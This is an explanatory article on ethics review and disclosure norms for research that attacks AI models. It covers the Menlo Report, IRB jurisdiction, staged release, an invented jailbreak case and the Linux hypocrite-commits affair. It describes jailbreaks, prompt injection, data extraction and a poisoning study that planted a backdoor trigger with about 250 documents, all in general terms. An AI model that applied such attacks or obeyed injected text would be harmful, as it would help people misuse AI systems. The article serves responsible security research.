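# Ethics review and disclosure norms for publishing attacks on AI models

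## What attack research publishes, and how it can cause harm

Attack research on AI models is the search for ways to make a model produce what it should refuse, reveal data it should keep private, or obey the wrong person. University groups, AI companies, non-profits, government institutes and individuals all do this work. An attack paper is any publication whose main result is such a method. It helps the developer, the company or group that makes the attacked model and could fix it, but it may also help anyone who wants to cause the same failure. Ethics review and disclosure norms are the rules and habits researchers use to decide whether to run such a study, whom to tell about the result, when to publish it and in how much detail.

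### The main kinds of attack

The best-known attack is the jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks because the attacker is the system's user. Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine trusted instructions and untrusted text in one prompt, so that a stranger's web page or email can steer the model. Data extraction recovers pieces of the training data by querying the trained model. Model stealing, which the taxonomy calls model extraction, recovers details of a model's design or its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training itself, for instance by planting malicious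 documents in the data. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with or without its owner's permission.

A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, while a narrow one may unlock only a single kind of answer in particular circumstances. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defended the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model but conceded that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks and that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for now. A few weeks later, the non-profit FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, with no universal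 jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. Within days, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cited a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Attacks on the strongest models have become expensive but are still being found, so researchers still have to decide what to publish.

### How much a paper can release

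Publishing an attack can mean releasing anything from the bare fact that a weakness exists to the dangerous text that a model produced. How much work is left for an attacker depends on what the paper releases.

| What the paper releases | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | Find it |
| Its general class | Work out a version that succeeds against the target |
| The method | Build it |
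| The code | Run it and pay for the queries |
| Working prompts | Copy them |
| The harmful outputs obtained | Nothing; the model is no longer needed |

The last row involves a different kind of danger. If researchers use a jailbreak to get usable weapon instructions from a model and then publish them, the published text is itself dangerous, and fixing the model later doesn't change that.

The other rows seem to run from least to most dangerous, but researchers do not always release material in that order. *REPRO* (2026), a tool for automated red-teaming, withheld the collection of attacks it had found but released its code, which readers can use to generate their own. Withholding the prompts therefore probably prevents less harm than it appears to. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed much less. It names the general classes of attack that worked,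 all of them already in the literature, and leaves out the exact wording on the ground that it would give attackers practical help and add little for researchers.

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which reports a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, falls between the two. The researchers gave OpenAI full details before publication, then described the method publicly while redacting the harmful parts of their prompt templates and shortening the sample outputs to a few steps. They argued that secrecy about the method would protect little, since anyone with ordinary access to the model could carry out the attack. But secrecy could still hinder would-be attackers who don't know the method, and the ease of the attack doesn't show that most of them already knew it.

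Results can also be sensitive, even when no attack is published with them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such models, so nobody can recall or patch the released copies. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The paper gives an overall grade for each model, along with results by type of harm and by category of attack, each pooled across all eight models. It withholds the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks. It also withholds each model's results by type of harm, which would show an attacker which model to try first.

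The immediate reason for that last omission was that the team could not yet give reliable margins of error for such fine-grained figures. For weapons capable of mass casualties, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results. Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it, a test that applies to every row of the table. They treated each release as irreversible.

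Researchers can withhold material from the public and still share it with selected people. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes four settings for any piece of research material: public, public with redactions, open only to vetted outsiders, or released after a delay. A team might send working prompts to the developer immediately, share them with a group replicating the study a month later, and publish them after a year or never. 0DIN, a programme that collects and publishes jailbreak reports, already uses two tiers. Most of its public entries give only the type of flaw, the model affected, the finder's name and a summary of the risk. 0DIN publishes the full technical record only for entries it has approved for full disclosure.

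### Harm from doing the research and harm from publishing it

An attack study can hurt people through the research itself or through its publication. The 2026 ethics guidelines from USENIX, the association behind one of the main computer-security conferences, require authors to describe separately how their research procedures affected each party and how publication might affect them. Authors must also justify both the decision to go ahead with the study and the decision to publish it.

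Running an attack study can cause harm even if the study is never published. Attacking a live service uses its provider's computing time and staff attention, and may corrupt the state of the system while other people are using it for ordinary purposes. The testers are at risk too. They may spend weeks reading disturbing output, and junior team members may not feel free to decline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also raise a legal concern, since probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, and the promises that protect good-faith security testers may not cover it.

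Publishing an attack can cause harm when other people later use it. The evidence that attackers want such material is fairly strong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help design explosives and plan attacks. Attackers can also act quickly. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the security firm Rapid7 that attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited vulnerabilities in ordinary software within a day of their disclosure. Released code can help them too. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that freely downloadable frameworks for AI-driven hacking now give anyone much of the machinery behind a suspected state-sponsored campaign it had documented in November 2025. Those frameworks use AI to attack other systems, so they are a related case rather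 than an example of attacks on AI models. None of this evidence traces a particular crime to a particular attack paper, but it makes it hard to believe that only defenders read such papers.

Testing an attack can cause harm even when publishing it does not, and vice versa. A team that attacks an open-weight model on its own computers does not burden a live service or affect other users, but publication may be most dangerous in this case because no developer can patch the copies already in circulation. Testing a prompt injection against a live assistant that other people depend on could do immediate damage, even if the team tells only the developer.

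No single check deals with both harm to participants and harm from publication. A university ethics board looks at a study's effects on its participants. A private report to the developer reduces the harm from publication by allowing time for a fix, but it doesn't help a tester who has already read the output. Conference reviewers can ask about both kinds of harm, but only after the experiments are over.

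### Where someone can step in

A project is easiest to change at the design stage. A team can run fewer queries, use a local copy instead of a live service, or pick a harmless stand-in for the dangerous request. It can also drop the project. USENIX tells authors and reviewers to accept that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it once done. In its guidelines, USENIX also asks for a stakeholder analysis, which lists everyone the study or its publication may affect, with the harms, benefits and mitigations for each. It suggests starting with the Menlo Report, a statement of ethical principles for computing research.

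The next review is by the university board, if there is one. In the United States this is the institutional review board (IRB), which approves research on human subjects; other countries have similar bodies. Many attack studies involve no human subjects. USENIX does not accept a board's approval as a substitute for the authors' own analysis, because it does not expect boards to know computer-security research well.

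Under coordinated disclosure, which many papers call responsible disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish after an agreed time, the embargo. USENIX expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, and may reject a submission if its authors delayed without a convincing reason. Practice elsewhere is looser, and neither *REPRO* nor *ADVERSA* notified the developers before publication. *ADVERSA* gave as its reason that the weaknesses were already public knowledge. *REPRO* offered to share its attacks with any affected developer that asked.

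A finding can also have large consequences without being published if researchers take it to somebody else. On the evening of 11 June 2026 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called too. By the following night the government had imposed export controls and Anthropic had cut off Fable 5 for every user. Anthropic showed the jailbreak report to Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist, who told Axios that the response was far out of proportion to the report's contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding when it could have fixed the flaw or paused access.

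Conference review takes place after the experiments, so reviewers can reject a paper or ask for changes but can't undo the experiments. At USENIX, every paper must include a section explaining its ethical reasoning, and the chairs may reject a paper without full review if that section is missing or inadequate.

The last point is the release of artifacts, which are the code, prompts, data and outputs that others need to reproduce the results. Researchers are often under pressure to release them. USENIX now requires authors to share artifacts when they submit, and to explain why if they hold something back. Acceptable reasons include the risk that attackers will use a method before defences are in place.

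Researchers can post a preprint, a version of a paper put online without waiting for peer review, before most of these steps have happened. Only their own decisions at the design stage are certain to come first. USENIX allows authors to post preprints during review. In the first round for its 2026 conference, submissions closed on 26 August 2025 and decisions came on 4 December, so an attack posted on the closing day would have been public for 100 days before the committee ruled on the paper. Lent and colleagues count posting to an open archive as public disclosure. They observe that a substantial number of papers in their field, particularly those on attack methods, appear on preprint archives, where peer review is not guaranteed.

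Independent researchers may face no outside check. They have no university board, they need not submit to a conference, and they often find no usable channel for reports, so some post their jailbreaks on X. Lent and colleagues see a milder version of this problem across the field, where most people who attack language models have no mandate from the organisations concerned and no direct accountability to those affected. Like well-meaning hackers who break in uninvited, they rely on their own moral judgement.

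### Why researchers disagree about publishing

Attack research is dual use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. The case for publishing is that defenders cannot fix a flaw they have not heard of, or check a fix without knowing what it should stop. A joint study of data poisoning by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Anthropic is a strong example. They found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean far more documents. UK AISI and Anthropic published the result to prompt work on defences.

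The Decoder reports that Anthropic defended the decision to publish despite the risk of inspiring attackers, partly because defenders can recheck both their data and their finished models, which gives them the advantage against poisoning. The trigger also only made the models produce nonsense, so publication was comparatively easy to justify. Publishing a working jailbreak that extracts weapons advice from an open-weight model is harder to justify, because the output is dangerous and defenders don't have the same advantage.

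Researchers also dispute how much defenders learn from a typical attack paper. A security researcher writing on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a leading machine-learning conference, complained that most new jailbreak papers report slightly higher success rates against known weaknesses. The researcher argued that a jailbreak paper deserves a place at a main conference only if it uncovers a new vulnerability or explores a new kind of threat. Colleagues replied that incremental work still draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. The researcher largely agreed, but thought the same people could usually do more good on other problems.

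## The Menlo Report's principles applied to an attack paper

The Menlo Report, security researchers' main statement of research ethics, took its principles from medicine. From 1932 to 1972, doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, studied the course of syphilis in poor Black men and withheld penicillin long after the profession knew it worked. In response, Congress created a national commission on research with human subjects in 1974. Its Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013) traces how these principles entered US regulations in 1981 and then the Common Rule, which fifteen more federal departments and agencies adopted in 1991.

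The push to adapt Belmont to computing came from people who studied botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, date the first papers proposing ethical standards for such work to 2009, after a dispute over whether researchers could infiltrate a botnet at all. A working group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security then met over sixteen months, much of the time in Menlo Park, California, and produced *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012). A draft went out for public comment in December 2011, and Dittrich and Kenneally amended it in August 2012. A 2013 companion volume by Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally works through real and invented cases.

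The Menlo Report keeps the Belmont Report's three principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Its larger change is to what should trigger ethical review. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues replace the Common Rule's test of whether a study involves human subjects with whether it could harm human beings, including people the researchers never meet. A jailbreak study can therefore qualify for review even if it has no human subjects. Bailey and colleagues explain the change by scale and speed. A drug trial enrols hundreds or thousands of people slowly enough for doctors to notice trouble and stop, while an action on a network can reach millions of devices in seconds.

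Conference organisers were slow to cite the Menlo Report. Hantke and colleagues reviewed 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS) and found no mention of it before 2022, when IEEE S&P cited it. By 2025, USENIX Security and NDSS had also cited it, but CCS had not. Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* that the Department of Homeland Security has since marked the Menlo Report as archived, without naming a replacement.

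The Menlo Report was not official policy even before it was archived. The department said so in its *Response to Comments Received for "The Menlo Report"* (2012), adding that the document was meant to set out principles and leave enforcement to others. Researchers follow it because they, or the conferences they submit to, find it useful, so the archiving matters less than it may seem to. But the 2012 text, which predates every chatbot that researchers apply it to, is now unlikely to be updated.

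### Four principles and an invented jailbreak

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a supervisor and two doctoral students discover a universal jailbreak while experimenting with an open-weight model on their own computers. A few trial queries show that it also works on three closed models, which three other developers offer only as online services. Nobody has published the technique, and the team can't tell whether attackers already know it. The students want to measure how often it succeeds on each of the four models. They plan to pay two student assistants to grade the answers, then publish the full method, code, prompts and outputs.

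Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who can't. Researchers apply it mainly through informed consent. They explain the risks in simple language, and the subject understands them, agrees freely, and can withdraw without penalty. In the invented study, the two assistants have the clearest claim to informed consent, since they would spend weeks reading instructions for violence and fraud. They need to know that before they accept the job. If the supervisor also marks their coursework, someone else should ask for their consent.

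The Menlo Report extends the same respect to people who are affected by a study but are not its subjects. Here that includes the other customers of the three online services, whom the team has no way to find and ask for consent. Ethics boards can waive consent where the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable without a waiver. The jailbreak team would struggle to justify a waiver for heavy testing on the live services, because it can do most of the work on a downloaded model.

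Under the principle of beneficence, researchers must avoid doing harm, increase a study's probable benefits and reduce its probable harms, but they need not eliminate risk. The Department of Homeland Security told commenters that US boards do not demand zero risk either, and that doing so would deprive the public of the benefits of research. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues weigh risks to individuals against benefits to society, so the publication or doctorate a researcher gains from an attack does not count as a benefit. They also hold researchers responsible for identifying plausible risks themselves rather than waiting for a board to spot them.

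The jailbreak team must consider accidents and criminal use of its results. It will hold a file of prompts that defeat four models and a larger file of dangerous answers. The Menlo Report recommends preparing a list of people to notify if something goes wrong, planning for unlikely but severe events, and destroying risky data once nobody needs it to reproduce the work. Its advice on destroying data concerns records that identify people, but a jailbroken model's answers should be handled the same way. So the team encrypts both files, finds a security contact at each developer before the main tests begin, and sets a date for deleting the answers.

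Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Researchers should not single out a group because it is convenient. A jailbreak study targets models, but it also affects the people who develop and use them. If the team tested only the cheapest service, a single company and its customers would bear the embarrassment and risk of a weakness that four models share. If the team warned only one developer, the warning would protect only that developer's customers.

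The Menlo Report's one paragraph on publishing vulnerabilities, under the same heading, says the balance of benefits depends on time, since attackers may exploit a published flaw before defenders can deal with it. Delaying publication helps with the three closed models, because each developer can change its service for every customer at once. It helps less with the open-weight model, because the developer can improve only the next version, though businesses that run the current one can put filters around it. But someone who has a model's parameters can often retrain it to drop its safeguards, so the jailbreak may add little to what a skilled attacker can already do with a private copy. It adds more for unskilled attackers and for outsiders who misuse a business's public chatbot.

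Respect for law and public interest has two parts. The first is compliance, which means that researchers should find out which laws, contracts and private agreements apply to their work and design the study to respect them. The Menlo Report lists computer crime, child pornography and acceptable-use policies among the relevant subjects, and all three could matter here. Some material is illegal to possess whatever the purpose, so the team leaves that category out of its tests. The terms of the three online services forbid attempts to obtain harmful output, so the team asks each developer for permission. If a developer refuses or never answers, the team has to decide whether running a few confirming queries justifies breaking the terms. The Menlo Report allows for cases in which the law goes against the public interest, but researchers then need an ethically defensible justification and must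 be ready to accept the consequences.

The second part is transparency and accountability. Researchers should document their methods, ethical reasoning, data and results, and make them available. The Menlo Report lets the form and extent of any release depend on the balance of risks and benefits, so a team can withhold its jailbreak prompts and still be fully transparent about why it did the study and how it judged the risks.

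### Listing who may gain or lose

None of this weighing is possible until the researchers know whom to weigh. The Menlo Report therefore puts stakeholder analysis before the principles, and USENIX Security now requires authors to do one or justify an alternative. Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, explain how to draw up the list. They leave the weighing of harms and benefits to others, and Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, supply a method for that, which they call ethics modeling. Together the two papers give roughly this procedure:

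1. Write down the problem and the methods. The problem determines who is exposed, and the methods determine how. Here the problem is a shared failure of safeguards, and the methods are automated tests and human grading.
2. List the direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or interact with it. These are the assistants, the team itself and the developers whose systems it tests.
3. Follow the consequences outwards to the indirect stakeholders. Davis and colleagues suggest end users, vulnerable groups, adversaries, other researchers, private and public institutions, and the wider public.
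4. For each stakeholder, name the assets at stake, such as health, privacy, income or reputation. Then take each possible decision in turn and list its benefits and harms, and the rights it would support or violate. Do this once on the assumption that no attacker appears and again on the assumption that one does.
5. Choose mitigations and go back to the list, because a change in the design can bring in new people. Davis and colleagues put this analysis at the start of a project and again when the team settles the detailed design.

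The line between direct and indirect stakeholders is not always clear. Davis and colleagues count adversaries as direct stakeholders when discussing one of their own examples, a tool for finding flaws in embedded network software, but as indirect stakeholders when summarizing it. The label matters little as long as adversaries are included. The Menlo Report includes malicious actors, even though nobody wants to serve their interests, because published results are valuable to them and a researcher has to understand that value in order to reduce it.

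For the invented jailbreak, the analysis might come out as follows.

| Stakeholder | Possible harms | Possible benefits | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants who grade answers | Distress; pressure to carry on | Pay and experience | Plain warning beforehand; freedom to stop without losing pay; automatic sorting, so that they read fewer answers |
| The research team | Banned accounts, legal threats, blame for misuse | Reputation, which does not count in the weighing | Legal advice; requests for permission |
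| Developers of the closed models | Urgent repair costs; bad publicity | A chance to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it | Private report before publication |
| Other customers of the closed services | Disruption during testing | A safer service after the fix | Few queries; bulk testing on the downloaded model |
| Developer of the open-weight model | Blame for copies it cannot recall | Better safeguards in the next version | The same report on the same day |
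| Businesses that run the open-weight model | Strangers misusing their products | A warning and advice on filters | Guidance for operators, published with the paper |
| People whom misuse could injure | Crimes that the jailbreak makes easier | Protection once developers act | No release of prompts, code or harmful outputs |
| Malicious actors | Loss of a technique they may already use | A ready-made attack | The same limits on release |
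| Other researchers | A result they cannot fully check | Knowledge of a new weakness | Full materials for vetted groups |

Most of the mitigations have few drawbacks. Moving the bulk tests to a local machine disadvantages no one. The exception is withholding the prompts and code, which protects potential victims but hinders other researchers. Vetted access only partly makes up for this, because a student at a small university, for example, may never get through the vetting.

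### The team's decision

In this case, the team should run a smaller study than it planned. It should run the full measurement on the downloaded model and send each closed service only enough queries to confirm that the jailbreak works there. It should use a harmless stand-in wherever one can show that a safeguard has failed. It should report the jailbreak to all four developers on the same day, before the full measurement starts, because the trial queries have already shown that the flaw is serious.

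After an embargo, the paper discloses that the weakness exists, along with its general class, the models affected, pooled success rates and the defences that operators can add. The developers receive full details, but the published version omits the working prompts, the code that produces them and the harmful answers, and it describes the method only as precisely as defenders outside the four companies need.

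The open-weight model limits what the team can release about all four models. If the jailbreak affected only the three closed models, the team could reasonably publish the method once their developers had confirmed fixes. But the method would still work on the open-weight model, so those fixes do not make it safe to describe in full. The decision could change if, for example, attackers turned out to be using the jailbreak already, because secrecy would then protect fewer people and the businesses running the open-weight model would have a stronger need for detail.

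A critic could fairly object that the team is guessing, because it does not know how many criminals would read the paper or how many would have found the jailbreak anyway. Kohno and colleagues regard such uncertainty as an unsolved problem for security ethics in general. The team's best defence is that it can publish the remaining details later if its caution proves excessive, but cannot retract them once they are out.

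### When good outcomes and people's rights conflict

In the invented case, a single decision could satisfy all four principles reasonably well. This will not always be possible, because the Belmont and Menlo principles combine two older ways of reasoning about ethics. Consequentialists choose whatever act produces the most good overall. Deontologists judge an act by duties and rights, which hold even when violating them would do more good. A standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless its operator diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A consequentialist would divert it because fewer people would die, but a deontologist who accepts a strict duty not to kill would not.

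Kohno and colleagues, two security researchers and a philosopher, designed security cases in which the two approaches conflict in the same way. In one case, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant that nobody can patch because the manufacturer has gone out of business. The case stipulates that nobody will ever exploit the flaw and that publishing it would teach the field nothing. If the researchers disclose it, some patients will live in fear, and others will remove or refuse a device that adds ten years to a life. The researchers should therefore keep quiet if the choice is judged by outcomes, but they should disclose if it is judged by rights. Patients cannot give informed consent to an implant while others conceal its defects from them, even if most patients would rather not know.

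An open-weight model resembles the implant, since nobody can repair the copies in use. Suppose its developer has closed down and a charity uses the model to run a free advice line for people who have no other source of help. News of the jailbreak might frighten the charity into shutting the line. If the team expects very little misuse, it would expect silence to do less harm overall, but the charity has a strong claim to know about a flaw in something it offers to vulnerable people.

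The comparison fails because the implant case stipulates that nobody will exploit the flaw, which no jailbreak team can assume. Dropping that assumption changes the argument from rights as well as the argument from outcomes. Kohno and colleagues accept that if disclosure led to more attacks on patients' devices, the rights of those patients would count too, so an appeal to rights does not automatically favor publishing. The jailbreak team can also tell the charity that the weakness exists and how to guard against it without describing the attack, an option the implant case excludes.

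In another of the cases, thieves post a company's job-matching AI online, together with the application files of everyone who used it. The victims ask for every copy to be deleted. Researchers could use the stolen material to find out whether the system is biased and how attackers could manipulate it. Many future applicants would benefit, so weighing outcomes favours the study. Under Kohno and colleagues' rights-based analysis, the study is impermissible because it would use the victims purely as a means to help others. Even contacting the victims to ask permission would involve using the stolen data. Papers on data extraction can raise a similar problem, because proving that a model leaks personal information may require researchers to collect and check the details of people who never agreed to it.

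In a third case, a member of a conference committee reads a confidential submission about a serious flaw in her own employer's product. Telling the company would have the better outcome, since it would protect millions of users. But she has a duty to stay silent, because she promised to keep submissions secret and peer review depends on such promises. The invented jailbreak team spares its reviewers this dilemma by reporting to the developers before it submits. Kohno and colleagues recommend looking for earlier decisions like this one that prevent a dilemma from arising.

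They also take a simple disclosure decision and change one fact at a time. In the basic version, both approaches agree that researchers who find a flaw should tell the manufacturer before the public. In the next, the manufacturer would ignore the flaw and sue to block publication, so a private report would leave its users worse off than any other choice. In a later version, the company would sue but also start on a fix at once, so the report would help users but harm the researchers. In the version after that, a lawsuit would stop a doctoral student from graduating and starting a job she has already accepted. In the last, most of the product's users are breaking the law, for instance by sharing explicit images of people without their consent, and exploiting the flaw would reveal who those users are.

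The student's version is the most relevant to the invented team because two of its members need publications for their doctorates. The right decision may go against the interests of the person making it, so Kohno and colleagues advise researchers to write those interests down before weighing the options. They present all these cases as material for discussion, with deliberately unrealistic choices between two options. They report no data on what researchers would choose.

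### Criticisms of the Menlo Report

The most common complaint is that the principles are hard to act on. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees described the Menlo Report as not very "actionable". Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers and found no standard that they all followed; most often they relied on instinct and experience. These are small interview studies of people willing to talk about ethics, so they can't show how widespread the difficulty is. But the invented case supports part of the complaint. The principles led the team to think about its assistants, other customers and the charity that might be running a flawed model, but the team still had to decide for itself how many queries are too many, how long an embargo should last and how precisely to describe a method.

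The Menlo Report is deliberately general. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues wrote it to cover future research as well as the research of their own day, and left the detail to the companion and to later guides. That is reasonable, but the later guides have gaps. Davis and colleagues drew their four worked examples from their own laboratory's papers, none of which presents an attack on an AI model. Listing the stakeholders can also be difficult. Some of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees could not find out who maintained a piece of flawed software, or who was using a network they wanted to measure. A team that has found a jailbreak for an open-weight model has the same problem, because it has no complete list of the people who run the model.

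The interviewees in Hantke and colleagues' study also thought the Menlo Report was too closely tied to the problems of its time, which is a fair criticism of its examples. The report discusses at length when researchers can waive consent because nobody can contact the owners of thousands of infected home computers, but it has only one paragraph about publishing vulnerabilities. That paragraph describes a race between attackers and defenders, which makes sense only if defenders can eventually finish patching, and they can't do that for copies of an open-weight model. The report's more general ideas have aged better. Asking whether a study could harm anyone suits jailbreak research better than asking whether it has human subjects, and so does treating malicious actors as readers of the paper.

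Another suggestion in the companion may suit dangerous attack research even better. Bailey and colleagues compare the riskiest computing studies with work on pathogens, which special biosafety committees oversee in the United States. Those committees include more experts in the field than an ordinary ethics board does, review projects more often, and match the required containment to the hazard. Bailey and colleagues thought a similar system might eventually be possible for computing. They had self-spreading malware in mind, but the comparison fits a study that extracts weapons advice from a model at least as well. The Menlo principles alone do not set a higher level of scrutiny for such a study than for one that gets a chatbot to produce rude replies.

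Davis and colleagues worry that ethics requirements could frighten researchers away from studying attacks, which would leave defenders further behind state-sponsored hackers and criminal gangs, who answer to no ethics board. They ask reviewers to focus on harms to real stakeholders and to discount overblown hypothetical harms. This advice is sound for ordinary software but harder to follow for AI models, because the gravest harms people fear from a jailbreak have not yet happened.

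The most serious objection is that the Menlo Report does not rank its principles. Kohno and colleagues point out that anyone who reasons from a set of principles needs concrete versions of them and rules for which takes priority when they conflict. The report settles one conflict by letting the balance of risks and benefits limit how much data researchers release, but it does not address most others. Many public comments on the draft concerned conflicts between ethics and the law, and the Department of Homeland Security replied that taking a position on them was beyond the document's scope.

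A fixed ranking would also cause problems. If good outcomes always came first, the jailbreak team could push a distressed assistant to keep grading because the results might protect thousands of people. If the right to know always came first, the team might have to give every business running the open-weight model the full details, which would soon reach attackers. Kohno and colleagues also use their disclosure cases to illustrate that small changes in the facts can reverse the right answer. They would prefer that the field collect worked cases and develop rules for types of case, so that researchers treat similar cases the same way.

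In the meantime they advise authors to analyse a hard decision both by its outcomes and by the rights involved, and to publish the reasoning even where the two analyses disagree. They acknowledge one weakness, which is that a team that has already decided to publish can pick whichever approach supports that decision. Doing the analysis before the decision makes this harder, though a reader of the finished paper usually can't tell which came first.

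## University ethics boards and the attack papers they do not review

If the team with the invented jailbreak took its plan to a US university's ethics board, or institutional review board (IRB), the board would probably reply that the study was outside its authority. IRBs oversee research on human subjects, and the Common Rule defines both "research" and "human subject". The rule's current wording, published in the government's online edition of federal regulations as eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, comes largely from a 2017 revision. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, reports that the Department of Health and Human Services intends to loosen the rule.

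### How a board decides whether it has jurisdiction

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. But Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that most universities generally require approval for human-subjects research regardless of who funds it. A company that funds its own red-teaming usually doesn't have to get such approval.

The work must also count as research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Attack papers nearly always qualify because they are meant to produce findings about models that other people can use. A developer that tests its own product only to fix it may not be doing research in this sense.

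Ethics boards do not review most attack papers because the research does not involve a human subject. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction and then studies it, or obtains, uses, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Interaction includes any communication with the person, and intervention includes manipulating their surroundings. Information is private if people reasonably expect that nobody is recording it, or if they gave it for a particular purpose and reasonably expect that it will not be made public, as with a medical record.

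Some studies with human subjects are exempt from most of the rule, including many anonymous surveys and much research on publicly available data. The rest go to a board of at least five people, which can approve a study, require changes or reject it.

A study that only sends prompts to a model and records the replies has no human subjects. The model is not a living individual, and its instructions for building a weapon are not information about a person. The researchers are not studying the developer's engineers, who may have to fix the model, or the people who might later be hurt by a criminal who read the paper. The definitions do not depend on how dangerous a result is, so even a jailbreak that extracts weapons advice falls outside them.

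### The clause on long-range effects

Even when a board reviews a study, it has little room to consider the effects of publishing it. Under section 46.111, the board must check that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. It should not treat the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks. The section's example is an effect on public policy.

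The clause usefully stops board members from blocking a study of, say, drug sentencing because they dislike the laws it might lead to. But a board that applies it to an attack paper counts the value of the new knowledge in the study's favour and ignores the harm other people may do with that knowledge.

A board has to weigh risks to research subjects, and the future victims of a jailbreak aren't subjects. The board would therefore gain little by arguing that "long-range" is the wrong description for a jailbreak that criminals copy on the day of publication, even though the regulation doesn't define the term.

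*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from the federal advisory committee SACHRP, recommends that boards try to reduce risks to people outside a study when those risks exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. It suggests judging such risks by their probability, size and foreseeability, and by how directly the research would cause them. A working jailbreak for an open-weight model could pose a serious risk by several of those measures. But the advice concerns studies that boards already review because they have human subjects. SACHRP concedes that published findings from other kinds of research can harm whole groups even though no board reviewed the study, and it leaves that problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

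A ruling of "not human-subjects research" means that the ethics board has no authority to review the study. Researchers and conference chairs have sometimes taken it to mean that the study is ethically sound, most notoriously in a 2021 case.

### Hypocrite Commits

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a stranger could slip a security flaw into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Developers called maintainers review each proposed change, or patch, before accepting it. The researchers reasoned that a small patch could fix a minor fault while introducing a worse one, and they called such patches hypocrite commits.

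The researchers sent their Linux kernel patches under false names. IEEE S&P (2021), the conference that accepted their paper, later found that they had sent five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. One was unrelated to the study and sent by accident, one was a valid fix that the maintainers accepted, and three contained flaws. The maintainers rejected all three flawed patches, though not necessarily because they had spotted the flaws. The university, in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), counts four patches in the study but says that all four, including the valid fix, stopped at the review stage. In both accounts, no flawed patch entered the kernel.

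Wu, Lu and their colleague Aditya Pakki explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. Any test of human vigilance has this problem. Companies that send fake phishing emails to their own staff avoid it by having a manager authorise the test, but nobody in the Linux project had authorised the Minnesota team to run theirs.

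Four reviewers at IEEE S&P rated the paper highly enough to put it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. After the researchers tweeted their abstract in November 2020, four security specialists sent the chairs a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* (Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues). They objected that the researchers had experimented on open-source developers with no sign of board approval. They also feared that automated systems might copy a flawed patch into older versions of Linux without its later fix.

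Months after the experiment, the chairs told the authors to consult their university's IRB. The board found that the study was not human-subjects research, so it was outside the board's jurisdiction, and the chairs kept the paper in the programme. They have since called their request a mistake, because researchers should get such a ruling before running an experiment.

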